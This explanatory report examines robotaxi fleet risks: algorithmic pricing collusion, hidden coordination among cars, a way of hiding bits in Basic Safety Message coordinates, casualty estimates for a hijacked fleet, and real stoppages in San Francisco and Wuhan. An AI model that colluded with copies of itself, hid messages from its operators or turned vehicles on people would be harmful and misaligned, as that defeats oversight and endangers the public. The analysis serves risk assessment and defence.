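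After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the programs typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made compared with ordinary competition. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and over several rounds both returned to the high level. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as punishment, which could keep prices up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each seller earns 10 a week at high prices and 6 in a price war, and a seller that undercuts its rival earns 15 for one week. Undercutting gains 5, so one week of retaliation, which would cost 4, is too little to deter it, but two weeks, which would cost 8, is enough.

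Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment and found the same high prices and the same reaction to a price cut. They then switched off learning and tested the programs' fixed policies. The retaliation deterred only price cuts that no profit-maximising seller would have chosen. Prices stayed high because the programs never tried the cuts that would have been profitable.

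Other explanations don't involve threats. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that simple programs can reach high prices just by estimating demand with a faulty model and choosing the best price according to that estimate. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a comparison of programs given different amounts of feedback. Those that learned what every possible price would have earned ended up with competitive prices, while those that saw only the result of their own choice made statistical mistakes and charged more.

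Researchers took six years to establish this much about two programs whose entire policies would fit in a spreadsheet. The high prices were easy to see, but economists with complete access to the programs still disagreed about what caused them. A fleet controller has millions of adjustable numbers, so people may find a joint behaviour far harder to explain than to notice.

The pricing results have limits as evidence about fleets. In the study by Calvano and colleagues, profits above the competitive level shrank as sellers were added, from 85% of the cartel gain with two sellers to 56% with four. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reports that high prices can collapse when a program meets opponents it did not train with. Neither limit is very reassuring for cars owned by one company, since they are not rivals and keep meeting copies of themselves. The pricing algorithms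 also learned slowly, but *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that more advanced algorithms learned collusive prices much faster in some runs.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes research in Germany which found that petrol margins rose after both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This evidence from a real market fits the simulations, although the margins do not show how the software produced the increase. Competing robotaxi companies might push up fares in the same way, which would cost passengers money but not kill anyone. The mechanism also applies to physical safety, because separate programs can settle into a pattern that benefits them and harms other people without sending any messages that an inspector could find.

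### Does opacity imply danger?

People who fear machine communication argue that cars drive better if they share information, so companies will let them. Training would make the messages efficient but not readable. People would then be unable to tell whether the messages are about a hidden pedestrian or a way for the cars to evade their operators' control, and might not find out until the cars act.

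The last step is the weak one, because an unreadable message need not contain a plan. The features in V2VNet are unreadable, but Wang and colleagues trained them to improve detection and prediction, and the receiving network uses them only for those tasks. To plan against their operators, the cars would need the same foresight, knowledge of the operators and means of affecting them as the dispatcher needed in the retrofit example. Training would also have to reward the cars for communicating about the plan. A car that plans only a few seconds ahead has no long-term plan to share.

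Machines can also carry out a harmful plan, or fall into a harmful pattern, without exchanging messages. This is how the pricing programs raised prices and Millard-Ball's cars blocked streets. Identical software makes such coordination easier. If training or a malicious programmer gave every car the same response to a particular date or road sign, thousands of cars could act together. Bengio and colleagues' warning that narrow agents might collude therefore applies even to a fleet whose cars have no radio link.

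So unreadable messages are neither sufficient nor necessary for a harmful plan, but they make one harder to investigate. An operator that cannot read the messages its cars exchange has to rely more on its other ways of discovering faults.

Competition law has a similar difficulty. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) argues that the law's focus on overt communication is counterproductive when learning algorithms set prices, because harmful coordination can develop through the market itself. A safety rule that only required cars' messages to be readable would likewise miss any coordination that developed without messages.

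### Watching, replaying and restricting

One reply to the argument is that people can see cars moving in public, whereas they could not see the estimates inside the pricing programs. In May 2026 residents of a dead-end street in Atlanta noticed a stream of empty Waymo cars driving in, turning round and leaving. One resident told WSB-TV that about 50 had come through between six and seven in the morning. Waymo said its fleet waits in certain busy areas so that it can respond quickly to demand, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street*.

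Observation worked in that case, but it was the neighbours who noticed the pattern. Neighbours also noticed the honking, which had gone on for two weeks by the time the Los Angeles Times published *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024). Each car in Atlanta was driving legally, and the pattern became obvious only to someone who stayed in one place and counted. An operator knows where all its cars are and could search for such patterns automatically if it had some idea of what to look for. Observation also happens only after the movement has begun, so it protects much better against a slow harm than against one that takes a few minutes.

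Operators can also replay what happened. Waymo (2024) described how its remote staff can view a car's camera feeds and rewind them to understand a scene. But as Waymo points out, the traffic in a recording does not react if the car does something different, so the company also uses simulations in which other vehicles respond. To study coordination, engineers would have to run many copies of the driving software together, change what one of them does and see how the rest respond. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this with two pricing programs. A fleet can face an enormous number of situations, and the important one may be one that nobody thought to simulate, such as a parking lot full of the company's own cars.

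A company can also restrict the format of the messages. Fixed fields leave much less room for hidden content than a feature map does, and the results from Toyota suggest that using them may reduce safety only slightly. But even a fixed field has some spare room. The Basic Safety Message gives latitude and longitude in steps of about a centimetre. If a car knows its position only to within a metre, roughly the last six binary digits of each coordinate are noise, and software could put other information there without visible effect. At ten messages a second, that allows about 120 bits per second, enough for a short instruction. Nothing in ordinary training would encourage a car to do this, and an operator could prevent it by rounding the coordinates. A restricted format is useful mainly because it makes accidental codes unlikely and deliberate ones easier to find, but it doesn't affect conventions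 that need no messages.

### How far robotaxis coordinate in 2026

Waymo's public documents describe a fleet that coordinates mostly through the company's central systems. Waymo (2020) explained that when a car finds that a road has changed, it can reroute itself and automatically share the change with the operations centre and the other cars in real time. The company's mapping team checks some of these reports before they reach the fleet. This is machine-to-machine coordination, but people can read and verify the messages, which concern changes such as a closed road or a new crosswalk.

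The cars also get the same driving behavior through software updates, which Waymo (2023) compared to giving one car a driving lesson that teaches all of them. The company positions idle cars where it expects customers, which residents in Atlanta noticed.

Waymo's cars seem to treat one another much like any other traffic. The company tells passengers that its cars use their own sensors and software to look for blockages and predict what nearby vehicles will do. Its August 2026 account of the driving system discusses cameras, lidar, radar and maps, but does not mention data from other cars' sensors. Wu and colleagues likewise describe today's autonomous vehicles as solitary. There is no public sign that Waymo's taxis exchange learned features or negotiate with one another, though companies do not publish everything and private trials of feature sharing are possible.

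Too little coordination may be the more common problem now. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, some stopped robotaxis blocked others. An analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society suggested that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. Companies therefore have a good safety reason to make their cars coordinate more closely, and the object lists that Toyota tested would let them do so in a form that engineers can read.

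## Models and estimates of the harm a hijacked or disabled fleet could do

A hijacker who took over the central systems that coordinate a fleet would control many cars at once. No one is known to have used a whole fleet to harm the public, so estimates of the harm come from scenarios, traffic models and arithmetic.

### Cars as one target among many

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, give the fullest analysis of scenarios. They sort several dozen possible disasters by how powerful the AI is and by who or what causes the harm, for example a careless programmer, a terrorist or the AI itself. They count only human extinction or the end of civilisation as a catastrophe, which is a higher threshold than Chin's. They leave out ordinary accidents with self-driving cars but include cars as one possible target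 of a "narrow AI virus".

Such a virus would be malicious software that could adapt to many kinds of hardware and use language well enough to trick people into installing it, but could not improve itself. The danger would depend on how many machines it reached and how much harm each could do. Infecting a few nuclear weapon controls could be enough to cause a catastrophe, but it would take a great many cars. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that self-driving cars "could hunt people", and they also discuss aircraft, home robots and factories. Their account is partly dated because general-purpose models can now write software and hold a conversation, so an attacker no longer needs a special narrow program for either. That may make an attack more likely, but it doesn't change how much harm a car can do.

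Turchin and Denkenberger also point out that a robot can have limited agency without general intelligence. A robotic car has a main goal, getting from A to B, and creates subgoals when it plans a route. Its world model includes the car itself, because it has to predict how its movements will affect traffic. They think people could turn machines with these abilities into weapons that choose their own targets. For instance, a car that predicts where a pedestrian will step in order to avoid them could, if hijacked, use the same prediction to hit them.

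Even so, Turchin and Denkenberger judge that a virus affecting only one of these domains would not cause an extinction-level catastrophe. That would require many viruses striking together, or one designed for maximum damage that reached almost every computerised system. People might still have time to switch off the most vulnerable systems, unless the attack came as a surprise everywhere at once. This judgement seems reasonable, but they don't support it with a death toll for any of the scenarios, and they leave the probabilities to future work.

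### How many stopped cars close a road

Physicists have modelled a less violent attack, in which the cars stop. *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) examines what the traffic would do afterwards, leaving aside how anyone might stop the cars. The physicists simulated a three-lane road, using standard equations for how drivers follow the car in front and change lanes. They then halted a random selection of cars and let the others try to get round them.

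In almost every run, traffic either kept moving slowly or stopped completely. It stopped completely in about 85% of the runs, but that isn't the probability that a real attack would stop traffic, because the runs ranged from no cars disabled to all cars disabled. The result depended on the number of disabled cars per kilometre, and hardly at all on how much other traffic was on the road. A road closes at once if disabled cars happen to block all its lanes, leaving no gap for another car to drive through.

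Vivek and colleagues derived a formula for the chance of this. Suppose a road of length *L* has *k* lanes, with *n* disabled cars in each lane at random positions. Two disabled cars in neighbouring lanes block both lanes if their centres are less than a distance *s* apart. They set *s* at 14 metres, twice the space a car takes up in dense traffic. The chance that a given pair is that close is

*q* = (*s*/*L*) × (2 − *s*/*L*).

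To close the whole road, one disabled car from each lane must line up with its neighbours. There are *N* = *n*^*k* ways to pick one car from each lane, so the chance that at least one of these combinations closes the road is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*^(*k* − 1))^*N*.

On a one-kilometre road with two lanes and six disabled cars in each, *q* is 0.014 × 1.986, or about 2.8%. There are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair blocks the road is about 64%. With a third lane, also containing six disabled cars, a blockage requires a trio, one car from each lane, in which both neighbouring pairs are close together. The chance of that is only 0.077% for each trio. There are 216 trios, so the chance of a blockage falls to about 15%.

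The formula treats the combinations as independent, which is not quite true, but it closely matched both the simulations and recordings of real drivers' positions. It works less well for a single lane, where it predicts a certain blockage whenever the density of disabled cars is above zero, even if there is only one disabled car for every ten streets on average. When Vivek and colleagues applied the formula to a city, every single-lane street therefore closed at once, which exaggerates the damage from a small attack.

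### Breaking up Manhattan

For each street on a map of Manhattan, Vivek and colleagues calculated the chance of a blockage and used it to decide at random whether the street was open. They then checked which junctions drivers could still reach from one another. Below about 10 disabled cars per kilometre per lane, only small areas were cut off, and people almost everywhere could still get to a hospital or fire station. At about 13, the network broke up, and the second-largest connected area was similar in size to the largest. Above about 20, almost every road was closed.

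Thirteen cars per kilometre per lane is about 10% of the cars that would fit on Manhattan's streets bumper to bumper, or 30% of those on the road in moderate traffic. Fewer stalled cars would be enough to delay emergency services. *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019), Georgia Tech's account of the study, gives the researchers' estimate that stalling 10% of all cars at rush hour would keep emergency vehicles from getting through quickly, and that stalling 20% would stop traffic entirely. New York's records show at most about 30 accidents at the same time, far too few to have these effects.

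Present robotaxi fleets are much too small to break up a large city's street network by stopping at random. The threshold is 13,000 disabled cars per 1,000 kilometres of traffic lane. Waymo's entire fleet of 4,488 cars, if gathered in one place, would reach that density on about 345 kilometres of lane, but the cars are spread across the country. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) relays a Bloomberg breakdown in which the largest group, in the San Francisco area, has just over 1,200 cars for more than 330 square miles. Manhattan is a small fraction of that size, and in the model more than 95% of its streets stayed open when fewer than about 2,500 cars stopped.

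The study was mainly about ordinary cars with an internet connection, which are far more numerous than robotaxis. Each of the four largest manufacturers had made about 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. If an attacker disabled all of one manufacturer's cars at rush hour, the chance of city-wide disruption would be over 40%. With two manufacturers, it would be over 95%. A robotaxi company's fleet would be as dangerous to a city once it made up a similar share of the traffic.

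Far fewer disabled cars could block a single neighbourhood than the whole city. In one random run of the model, 2,500 disabled cars closed over 70% of the roads just south of Central Park while the rest of the city remained connected. The model places cars at random, whereas real robotaxis gather where their operator expects customers, as they did on the dead-end street in Atlanta.

### When the jam spreads

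The Manhattan model describes only the first moments after the cars stop. Peter Yunker, who co-led the work, told Georgia Tech that it left out traffic spilling from blocked roads into others, and that including it would probably reduce the number of cars needed "significantly". He also expected cities without a regular grid, such as Atlanta, Boston and Los Angeles, to fare worse because they have fewer alternative routes. However, the model also leaves out people pushing stalled cars to the kerb or towing them away. The researchers stressed that they are not cybersecurity experts and made no claim about how likely such an attack is.

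*Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (Vivek, 2020) also accounts for traffic backing up from blocked roads onto others. Its first test uses a grid of 80 roads. An average trip uses five of them, so one blocked road affects about 6% of trips. Drivers who can't get through form a queue, and every 25 cars in the queue fill another road. Once 225 cars have joined, ten roads are full. By the paper's formula, about 48% of trips then run into the jam, so the queue grows about eight times as fast as it did at the start.

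Vivek used phone-location records of where people in Boston travelled between 7:30 and 8:30 a.m. Almost 80% of the fastest routes passed through 5% of the junctions. If the first blockages were at the busiest junctions, stopped vehicles would fill half the city's road space in two to four hours.

The calculation assumes that people keep setting out at the rush-hour rate and all take the normally fastest route. In reality, many would hear about the jam and stay at home or turn back, so it would probably grow more slowly. But the result is a good reason not to treat 13 cars per kilometre per lane as a safe limit, because a much smaller number could produce the same gridlock by the afternoon if nobody cleared the roads.

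One remedy in the Manhattan study is to divide the cars among separate networks. If each of 20 networks controlled 5% of a city's connected cars, an attacker who got into one would have less than a 10% chance of breaking up the city's road network. Robotaxi companies instead use one dispatch service and one update channel for all their cars. A company could divide those systems by city or by group of cars, but repairs would be slower and its engineers would have more work.

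Neither model estimates deaths. The most obvious cause would be ambulances and fire engines arriving late, which can happen without citywide gridlock. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) lists real cases in which driverless vehicles got in the way of emergency services. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a large city has 1,000 urgent calls a day and that gridlock makes an extra 5% of them fatal, causing 50 more deaths a day. To kill three million people this way, 200 such cities would have to stay gridlocked for 300 days. Tow trucks would clear the streets long before then, so delays to emergency vehicles alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe.

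### How one estimate reached 3,000 deaths

The best-known estimate of deaths from a hijacking concerns ordinary, human-driven cars. *Kill Switch*, a 2019 report that the American campaign group Consumer Watchdog produced with help from anonymous car-industry engineers, warned that a rush-hour attack could kill about 3,000 people, roughly as many as the attacks of 11 September 2001. The estimate assumes that malicious software disables safety equipment in one manufacturer's cars from a single model year, around three million vehicles.

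| Assumption | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| One manufacturer's cars from one model year | 3,000,000 cars |
| The software gets into 80% of them | 2,400,000 cars |
| 7% of those are on the road at the time | 168,000 cars |
| 80% of those crash | 134,400 crashes |
| One crash in 200 is fatal, the usual American rate | 672 deaths |

These assumptions give one death for about every 4,500 cars sold, or fewer than 700 deaths in all. Consumer Watchdog argued that the true rate could be much higher, because airbags might not work, the attacker would be trying to kill people, and hospitals would have too many patients at once. It considered one death per 1,000 cars a reasonable upper figure, which gives the 3,000 deaths. That rate is about four and a half times the first one, and no data supports an increase of that particular size.

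However, the higher rate isn't absurd. It implies that one crash in 45 is fatal instead of one in 200, but most ordinary crashes are minor, and crashes in cars with no working brakes or airbags would be worse. Two other assumptions inflate the estimate. Rush-hour traffic is often slow, which makes crashes less deadly, and the calculation counts a separate crash for every affected car, although many would hit each other. The first assumption, that an attacker could get into 80% of three million cars without anyone noticing, probably has the least support. The next section examines what real security breaches have achieved.

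Three thousand deaths would be a mass-casualty event, but about a thousandth of the toll of a catastrophe. The Independent's *Hackers now able to take control of cars to cause deliberate accidents* quoted Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, as saying that any nation able to launch a cyber-strike "could kill millions of civilians by hacking cars". NYU's *Cyber criminals working for enemy states could ‘kill millions’* (2017) repeats the warning, but neither gives a calculation.

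Consumer Watchdog's figures provide a rough check. If 19 million vehicles are 7% of those in the United States, the country has about 270 million. At one death per 1,000 vehicles, an attack on all of them would kill 270,000 people. Two million deaths would require a rate more than seven times higher and access to every make and model, including old cars with no internet connection. Cappos may have had in mind a longer attack, or one that also caused other systems to fail, but crashes alone would be very unlikely to kill millions.

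### A ceiling on direct deaths

Unlike the cars in that estimate, most robotaxis are on the road for much of the day. A hijacker might also be able to steer them at people, whereas a driver whose brakes fail will try to avoid hitting anyone. John Carlin, then a senior US Justice Department official, warned that remote control of cars could have far worse consequences than the July 2016 attack in Nice, in which one truck killed 84 people by the count at the time (Szczesny, 2016).

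If every vehicle killed as many people as that truck, 36,000 vehicles would kill three million. The average for a whole fleet would be far lower, although no one has measured it. The truck was heavy, and its driver took a dense crowd by surprise. A city has few such crowds at any moment, and most of a hijacked fleet would be on ordinary streets, where people are spread out and can step behind a wall or a parked car.

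The following table is an illustration, not a forecast. It uses a deliberately high average of two deaths per vehicle in a hijacked fleet, counting vehicles that are parked at a depot or driving through an empty suburb. For comparison, the last column uses Consumer Watchdog's higher death rate, which works out at one death for every 56 affected cars on the road, and treats the whole fleet as being on the road.

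| Vehicles hijacked | Deaths at two per vehicle | Deaths at one per 56 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 4,488 (Waymo, November 2026) | 9,000 | 80 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 180 |
| 120,000 | 240,000 | 2,100 |
| 1 million | 2 million | 18,000 |
| 1.5 million | 3 million | 27,000 |
| 410 million | 820 million | 7.3 million |

The two columns differ by a factor of 112, so deaths per vehicle is the most uncertain number in the calculation. Even in the high column, Waymo's current fleet could cause a mass-casualty event, but one far smaller than a catastrophe.

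The 10,000 vehicles in the second row are close to the minimum combined size of four of the largest robotaxi fleets. Chinese operator Pony.ai had 2,768 vehicles at the end of September, according to its quarterly results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Adding Waymo's cars, Tesla's 1,302 in Texas and the 1,200 or more that Apollo Go would need for its mileage gives about 9,760. But these companies run different software in different countries, so an attacker would have to break into each one separately.

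Fleets of more than 100,000 exist only as ambitions. The ride-hailing company Uber eventually wants 120,000 robotaxis, according to InsideEVs' *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There*, but it has set no date for this and is aiming for only 2,000 by the end of 2027. Uber also relies on several partners for the driving software, which might limit how many cars one intrusion could reach. The million in the fourth row is Morgan Stanley's estimate for all of China's operators combined in 2035, so a single hijacked fleet of 1.5 million would be 50% larger than that whole industry.

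Extinction would be much harder to cause. At two deaths per vehicle, killing a tenth of humanity would take over 400 million vehicles, and killing everyone would take more than four billion. The victims would also have to stay near roads. This supports Turchin and Denkenberger's judgement that an attack through one domain would not cause human extinction.

For scale, the World Health Organization estimates that about 1.2 million people die on the world's roads every year. The 20,000 deaths in the second row equal about six days of that toll, and three million equal two and a half years. Ordinary road deaths are scattered across the world and hospitals are prepared for them, while a hijacked fleet would concentrate its victims in a few cities on one day.

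### Why the toll would probably be much lower

The death rate would fall as people got off the streets. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each hijacked car at first kills one person every 15 minutes, and that this rate halves every ten minutes. However long the attack lasts, the total can't exceed about 0.96 deaths per car, and half of those occur in the first ten minutes. For the total to reach two deaths per car, the rate would have to take about 21 minutes to halve. A surprise attack on a busy evening might briefly be that deadly, but warnings would reach other neighbourhoods and cities within minutes.

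A hijacked car may also be unable to drive on after hitting a wall or another vehicle, and its wreck becomes an obstacle for the rest of the fleet. The Manhattan model therefore implies that a fleet large enough to run over and kill many people in one city could soon block the roads it needs. Police and residents could block others with trucks or buses.

A hijacked fleet could drive for only about a day before running out of energy. Waymo's cars are electric and can drive a few hundred kilometres on a charge. UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* notes that the company relies on depot staff to charge and maintain them, and those staff would presumably refuse to charge a car that had been hitting people. Petrol cars also need someone to refuel them.

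Operators can cut the cars' connections, which would stop a hijacker who had to keep sending commands. But if someone had already altered the software on board, the cars could keep driving without a connection, and the company could no longer order them to stop. Consumer Watchdog wants every car to have a physical switch, costing about 50 cents, that lets its owner disconnect it from the internet. An empty robotaxi has nobody on board to press the switch. A separate device that stops the car when it receives an authenticated signal would be more useful, provided an intruder in the main system couldn't disable it.

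Far more capable driving software would weaken some of these limits. Cars running it could avoid wrecks, find a way round closed streets and stay undamaged for longer. They still couldn't follow people up stairs, and they couldn't recharge themselves unless the company had also automated its depots, which is quite likely because it would save on wages. With automated depots, an attack could in principle continue for days, but by then most people would be indoors and the authorities could cut the power to the chargers.

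### What the ceiling leaves out

The table counts only people the vehicles hit, so it leaves out indirect deaths from late ambulances and missed deliveries. It also leaves out attacks on several kinds of machine at once, which worried Turchin and Denkenberger most. In such an attack, hijacked cars might add to the confusion while failures elsewhere, such as in the power supply, cause most of the deaths.

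Retaliation could matter more than any of these. The attacks of 11 September killed about 3,000 people, and the wars that followed killed many times that number. If a government concluded that a rival state had used a robotaxi fleet to kill 20,000 of its citizens, it might respond with military force. It might also blame the wrong state, since the origin of a cyberattack is often hard to establish. Cappos pointed out to The Independent that many of America's enemies have nuclear weapons, so an attack with a fleet far too small to kill millions could start a war that did. Any other weapon that can kill 20,000 people in a day could also start such a war, but few others are already in the target country's cities with its permission.

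## Stoppages, shared faults and security breaches in deployed fleets

Since December 2025, robotaxis have stopped in large numbers at least three times, twice in San Francisco and once in Wuhan. As far as anyone knows, no attacker was involved. Officials and passengers could report what happened in these cases, whereas the hijacking estimates depend on assumptions about what cars and people would do. Each event involved hundreds of cars at most, far fewer than it took to break up the street network in the Manhattan model.

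### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state's two robotaxi regulators, that 829 of its cars spent some time in the area without power between noon and 11 p.m. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and Waymo says this worked well for the first few hours. But in uncertain cases, a car could also send a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to cross, and it waited at the junction for the answer. At about 5 p.m. these requests began to arrive much faster than usual. Answers slowed, more cars stood still, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

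A small shortage of assistants can cause a long delay. Suppose, with invented timings, that an assistant takes half a minute to answer each request and that a car drives for five minutes after an answer before sending another request. If all of Waymo's 70 on-duty assistants worldwide worked on San Francisco, they could answer 140 requests a minute, and each of the 829 cars would wait a little under a minute for each answer. If half the assistants were busy with other cities, the wait would be almost seven minutes.

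News reports often exaggerated the number of stalled cars. Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) wrote of more than 1,500 confused robotaxis. But only about 800 cars were in the area, and some stopped more than once, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo reported that more than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Some stops had ordinary causes such as congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, or about 4% of the stops, which is consistent with Waymo's figure. At a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

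According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had started the power cut. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprint from the San Francisco Chronicle, reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. about a car that was blocking a fire engine. City staff had trouble reaching the company any other way. They called its hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Neither Waymo's filing nor SFCTA's account mentions a death.

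CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* instead attributes the stoppage to a mobile network failure that cut off the cars' contact with the company. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS that the cars could have pulled over without a connection but that regulators had required one. Some cars may well have lost their connection, but Waymo's filing doesn't mention this, and a backlog of requests could build up only if many cars could still send them.

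Waymo changed its software so that it can mark a region as having a blackout, and cars there now request confirmation from a person less often. It also set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the company had some grounds for letting them cross without confirmation. However, Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution, and with fewer of them a person is less likely to catch a car's mistake at a dark junction. The new software should make a mass stoppage less likely, but it makes the fleet more dependent on the shared software that decides when each car crosses.

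A different kind of emergency could have been worse for the city. Philip Koopman told Reuters, in a report carried by Cyprus Mail, "If this had been an earthquake, it would have been a problem". Koopman and Missy Cummings both want regulators to require extra permits for fleets above a certain size, so that operators have to show they can handle a large-scale failure. That seems sensible, because a staffing plan that works for 100 cars may fail with 800.

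### The system failure in Wuhan

At about 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, people in Wuhan began calling the police about Baidu robotaxis that had stopped in the road. The police blamed a "system malfunction" that had halted more than 100 cars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road while traffic passed on both sides. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local reports that people were stuck for nearly two hours.

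The police reported no injuries. However, several drivers failed to stop in time and hit stationary robotaxis from behind, according to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. At higher speeds such crashes could easily kill people. Some of the cars in Wuhan stopped on roads built for fast driving, whereas those in San Francisco had stopped at junctions where traffic was already slow.

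Baidu has confirmed neither of the two published accounts of the cause. The 凤凰网 article says the cars lost contact with the company's servers, which triggered their fallback of stopping on the spot. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, a Taiwanese report that relays Nikkei Asia and Reuters, says the preliminary finding of the official investigation is that a Baidu engineer ordered the cars to stop where they were in traffic to collect data.

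If the second account is correct, one authorised employee was able to stop more than 100 cars on public roads without a bug or an intruder being involved, and no second person or automatic check prevented it. An intruder who obtained that employee's access could presumably have done the same. If the first account is correct, the central service was a single point of failure, and the fallback response to a communications fault left the cars obstructing the road. In both cases, the stoppage came through a system that all the cars shared.

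Baidu suspended its entire Wuhan service the next day. Service did not resume until August, in three districts, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). By early September the company had not published the cause or explained what it had changed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Other operators therefore can't easily check whether their own fleets have the same weakness.

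### Empty batteries and flooded streets

On 4 July 2026, crowds leaving San Francisco's Independence Day fireworks all at once jammed the roads. Dozens of Waymo cars were stuck near the Presidio, a large park by the Golden Gate Bridge, and some ran out of charge and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo staff and the fire department took several hours to clear them. Two other Waymo cars drove over fireworks and caught fire, but nobody was hurt. Mayor Daniel Lurie then raised the stoppage with the state, according to *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026).

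In this case, the cars failed together because many had gone to the same event and run down their batteries in the same queue. This did not require a fault in the software or the central service. Ordinary electric cars can run out of charge too, but their owners are there to push them aside. An empty robotaxi blocks its lane until someone equipped to move it arrives, and on such a night the tow truck is delayed by the same traffic jam.

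Waymo reacted sooner in November 2026, when heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced the number of cars on the road. It paused the service at about 11 a.m. Even so, one car blocked a flooded junction, and another broke down elsewhere. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May over flooded roads. The recall update has not completely solved the problem, but taking cars off the streets before the worst of the storm probably kept the stoppage small.

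| Event | Immediate cause | Cars | Duration | Reported harm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 20 December 2025 | Power cut, then too many requests for help | 829 in the area; at least 63 retrievals | Service back the next day in most areas | Ambulance 40 minutes late; firefighters blocked at two fires | Software update, alerts, more training |
| Wuhan, 31 March 2026 | "System malfunction"; details disputed | More than 100 | Passengers stuck for up to two hours; service closed for four months | Several rear-end collisions; no injuries | Not published |
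| San Francisco, 4 July 2026 | Holiday traffic jam and empty batteries | Dozens | Several hours | Worse congestion; no injuries | Staff and firefighters cleared the cars |
| San Francisco, 18 November 2026 | Flooded streets | At least two blocked or disabled | At least four hours | Blocked traffic | Smaller fleet, then a pause |

A single car can delay an ambulance. The day before the San Francisco hearing, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, according to KQED. Large stoppages are dangerous partly because they create many chances for such delays at once, when the people who could clear the road are already busy.

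### One error in every car

In the stoppages, the cars or their operators at least detected that something was wrong. Other shared faults have let cars keep driving when they should have stopped. In the clearest example, from the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin drove past school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop signs out, which American drivers must stop for. Human drivers also do this, but they make the mistake independently of one another, while Waymo's cars all had the same fault.

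Waymo made the repair the same way, sending a new version of the software to the whole fleet in November, so no owner had to visit a garage. It formally recalled about 3,000 cars in December. Jacobs also mentions the recall in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. But cars went on passing school buses after the update. One update can correct an error in thousands of cars only if the engineers have understood the error. Otherwise, the cars remain faulty while the company believes it has fixed them.

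Waymo's cars also kept entering closed freeway construction zones after the company made changes to prevent it. Waymo returned its cars to freeways after the software update of June 2026, but 11 have entered closed lanes since 1 October, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Three did so on 9 November, three days after Waymo changed its operating limits to keep its cars away from such closures. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) quotes the department's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo told Kelety that the recent cases on one California freeway had caused no injuries or collisions.

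These errors are rare per mile driven. At its February rate of four million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would have driven about 23 million miles between 1 October and 9 November, or roughly two million for each of the 11 cars that entered a closed lane. But three cars did so on the same day in November, and the DMV cited another case, on 5 November, that also involved three cars. Such groups would be extraordinarily unlikely if each car erred independently once in two million miles. They make sense if every car has the same fault and several cars meet the same cones.

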